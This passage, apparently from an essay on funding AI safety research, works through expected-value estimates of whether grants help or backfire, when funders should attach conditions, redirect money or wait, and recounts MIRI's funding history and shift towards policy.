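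*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* favours work like the third project. In the good outcome it describes, developers that fail mandatory checks have to slow down, which gives researchers more time, and fines push developers that evade them out of the race. But that outcome requires strong safety research as well as strong policy work, because regulators need to know what to check. The argument therefore supports moving money towards enforcement only until a lack of good technical methods becomes the main obstacle.

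Without more information about these three proposals, the funder should probably fund the standard if adoption is plausible, fund the test under strict conditions, and decline the training method.

### When to fund, attach conditions, redirect or wait

A funder can make a grant without special conditions if the grant would do better than the alternative even on a pessimistic estimate of b. Few projects with commercial uses will pass this test, but research often will if it measures a danger, works only on systems already in use and involves no risky experiments.

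Attaching conditions to a grant is the best choice when most of the harm comes from one source and the grantee can reduce it without losing much of the benefit. Suppose that, in the worked example, a condition would halve the harm from a severe backfire, from 2.5 to 1.25 in a million, but reduce the benefit by a tenth. With a at 0.9 and the average b at 0.74, the grant would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.16 in a million and save 1,280 expected lives, whereas without the condition it would lose 1,920.

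The condition also makes the disagreement about probabilities less important. If the chance of a severe backfire is between 20% and 50%, the grant with the condition saves between 600 and 2,640 expected lives. It beats nets throughout that range, so even someone who won't name a single probability can choose it, provided they count only these effects.

Redirecting the money makes sense when the harm and the benefit come from the same feature. If a method is dangerous because it makes agents more useful, and is safe only if nobody uses it, no condition on the grant will help. The funder should also redirect the money when a developer would pay for the work anyway. The applicant's skills may still be valuable for another project, such as testing other people's methods.

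Waiting is worthwhile if the funder expects to learn something that could change the decision, and if that knowledge is worth more than what is lost by waiting. Compared with buying nets at once, the 80% reliable study is worth about 1,200 more lives and the condition about 1,000 more. If both were immediate and the funder could get only one, the study would be slightly better. But if the study takes a year and the research loses a third of its effect in that time, the study's value falls to about 740 lives, and attaching the condition and funding now is better.

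Delay is probably harmful when AI is advancing quickly, because safety work is useless if it is finished after the dangerous system exists. A funder who waits should therefore decide what it is waiting for and set a deadline. It should not wait until it is certain whether the research does more good than harm, because then it would never fund anything.

In a later summary, DiGiovanni says his argument might not rule out some cautious options, such as saving money until people understand the situation better. He also mentions honesty and compassion, which can guide people even if nobody can add up the total consequences. A funder who accepts his view can still refuse to pay for a test that endangers strangers' computers, because the owners never agreed to the risk.

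### What funders and MIRI have done

MIRI's history includes several of these choices. In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors to wait. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI despite having reservations, and continued after the grants of 2016 and 2017. It recommended about $2.1 million over two years in 2019, and in April 2020 MIRI announced a further $7.7 million over two years, which raised the support from roughly $1 million a year to nearly $4 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of the network's currency.

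MIRI has changed direction twice. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but later came to think that advanced AI could be dangerous, and by 2005 MIRI was working on the risks. In January 2024, MIRI announced that during the previous year it had shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication, though it has continued some technical research. It now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans until people understand such systems much better.

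In this example, MIRI, the organisation that had worked on the technical problem for longest, redirected its effort towards enforceable limits. But this is weak evidence that technical research backfires. By then MIRI had concluded that continued AI development would lead to human extinction by default. That is a reason to think that a, the chance of its research helping, was too low, but it is little evidence about b, the chance of its research backfiring.

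Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which made it similar to a grant with conditions. But the seat gave Open Philanthropy much less influence once OpenAI had commercial investors.

Much of the next funding for AI risk research may come from people who became rich through Anthropic, and funders in effective altruism already expect these donations to change the field considerably. These donors may understand AI better than most foundations do. But those who still own shares will profit if the company grows, so they could easily underestimate the harm from research that improves its products. Such a donor can ask somebody with no stake in any AI company to estimate b, and agree beforehand not to fund the research if b is larger than a.
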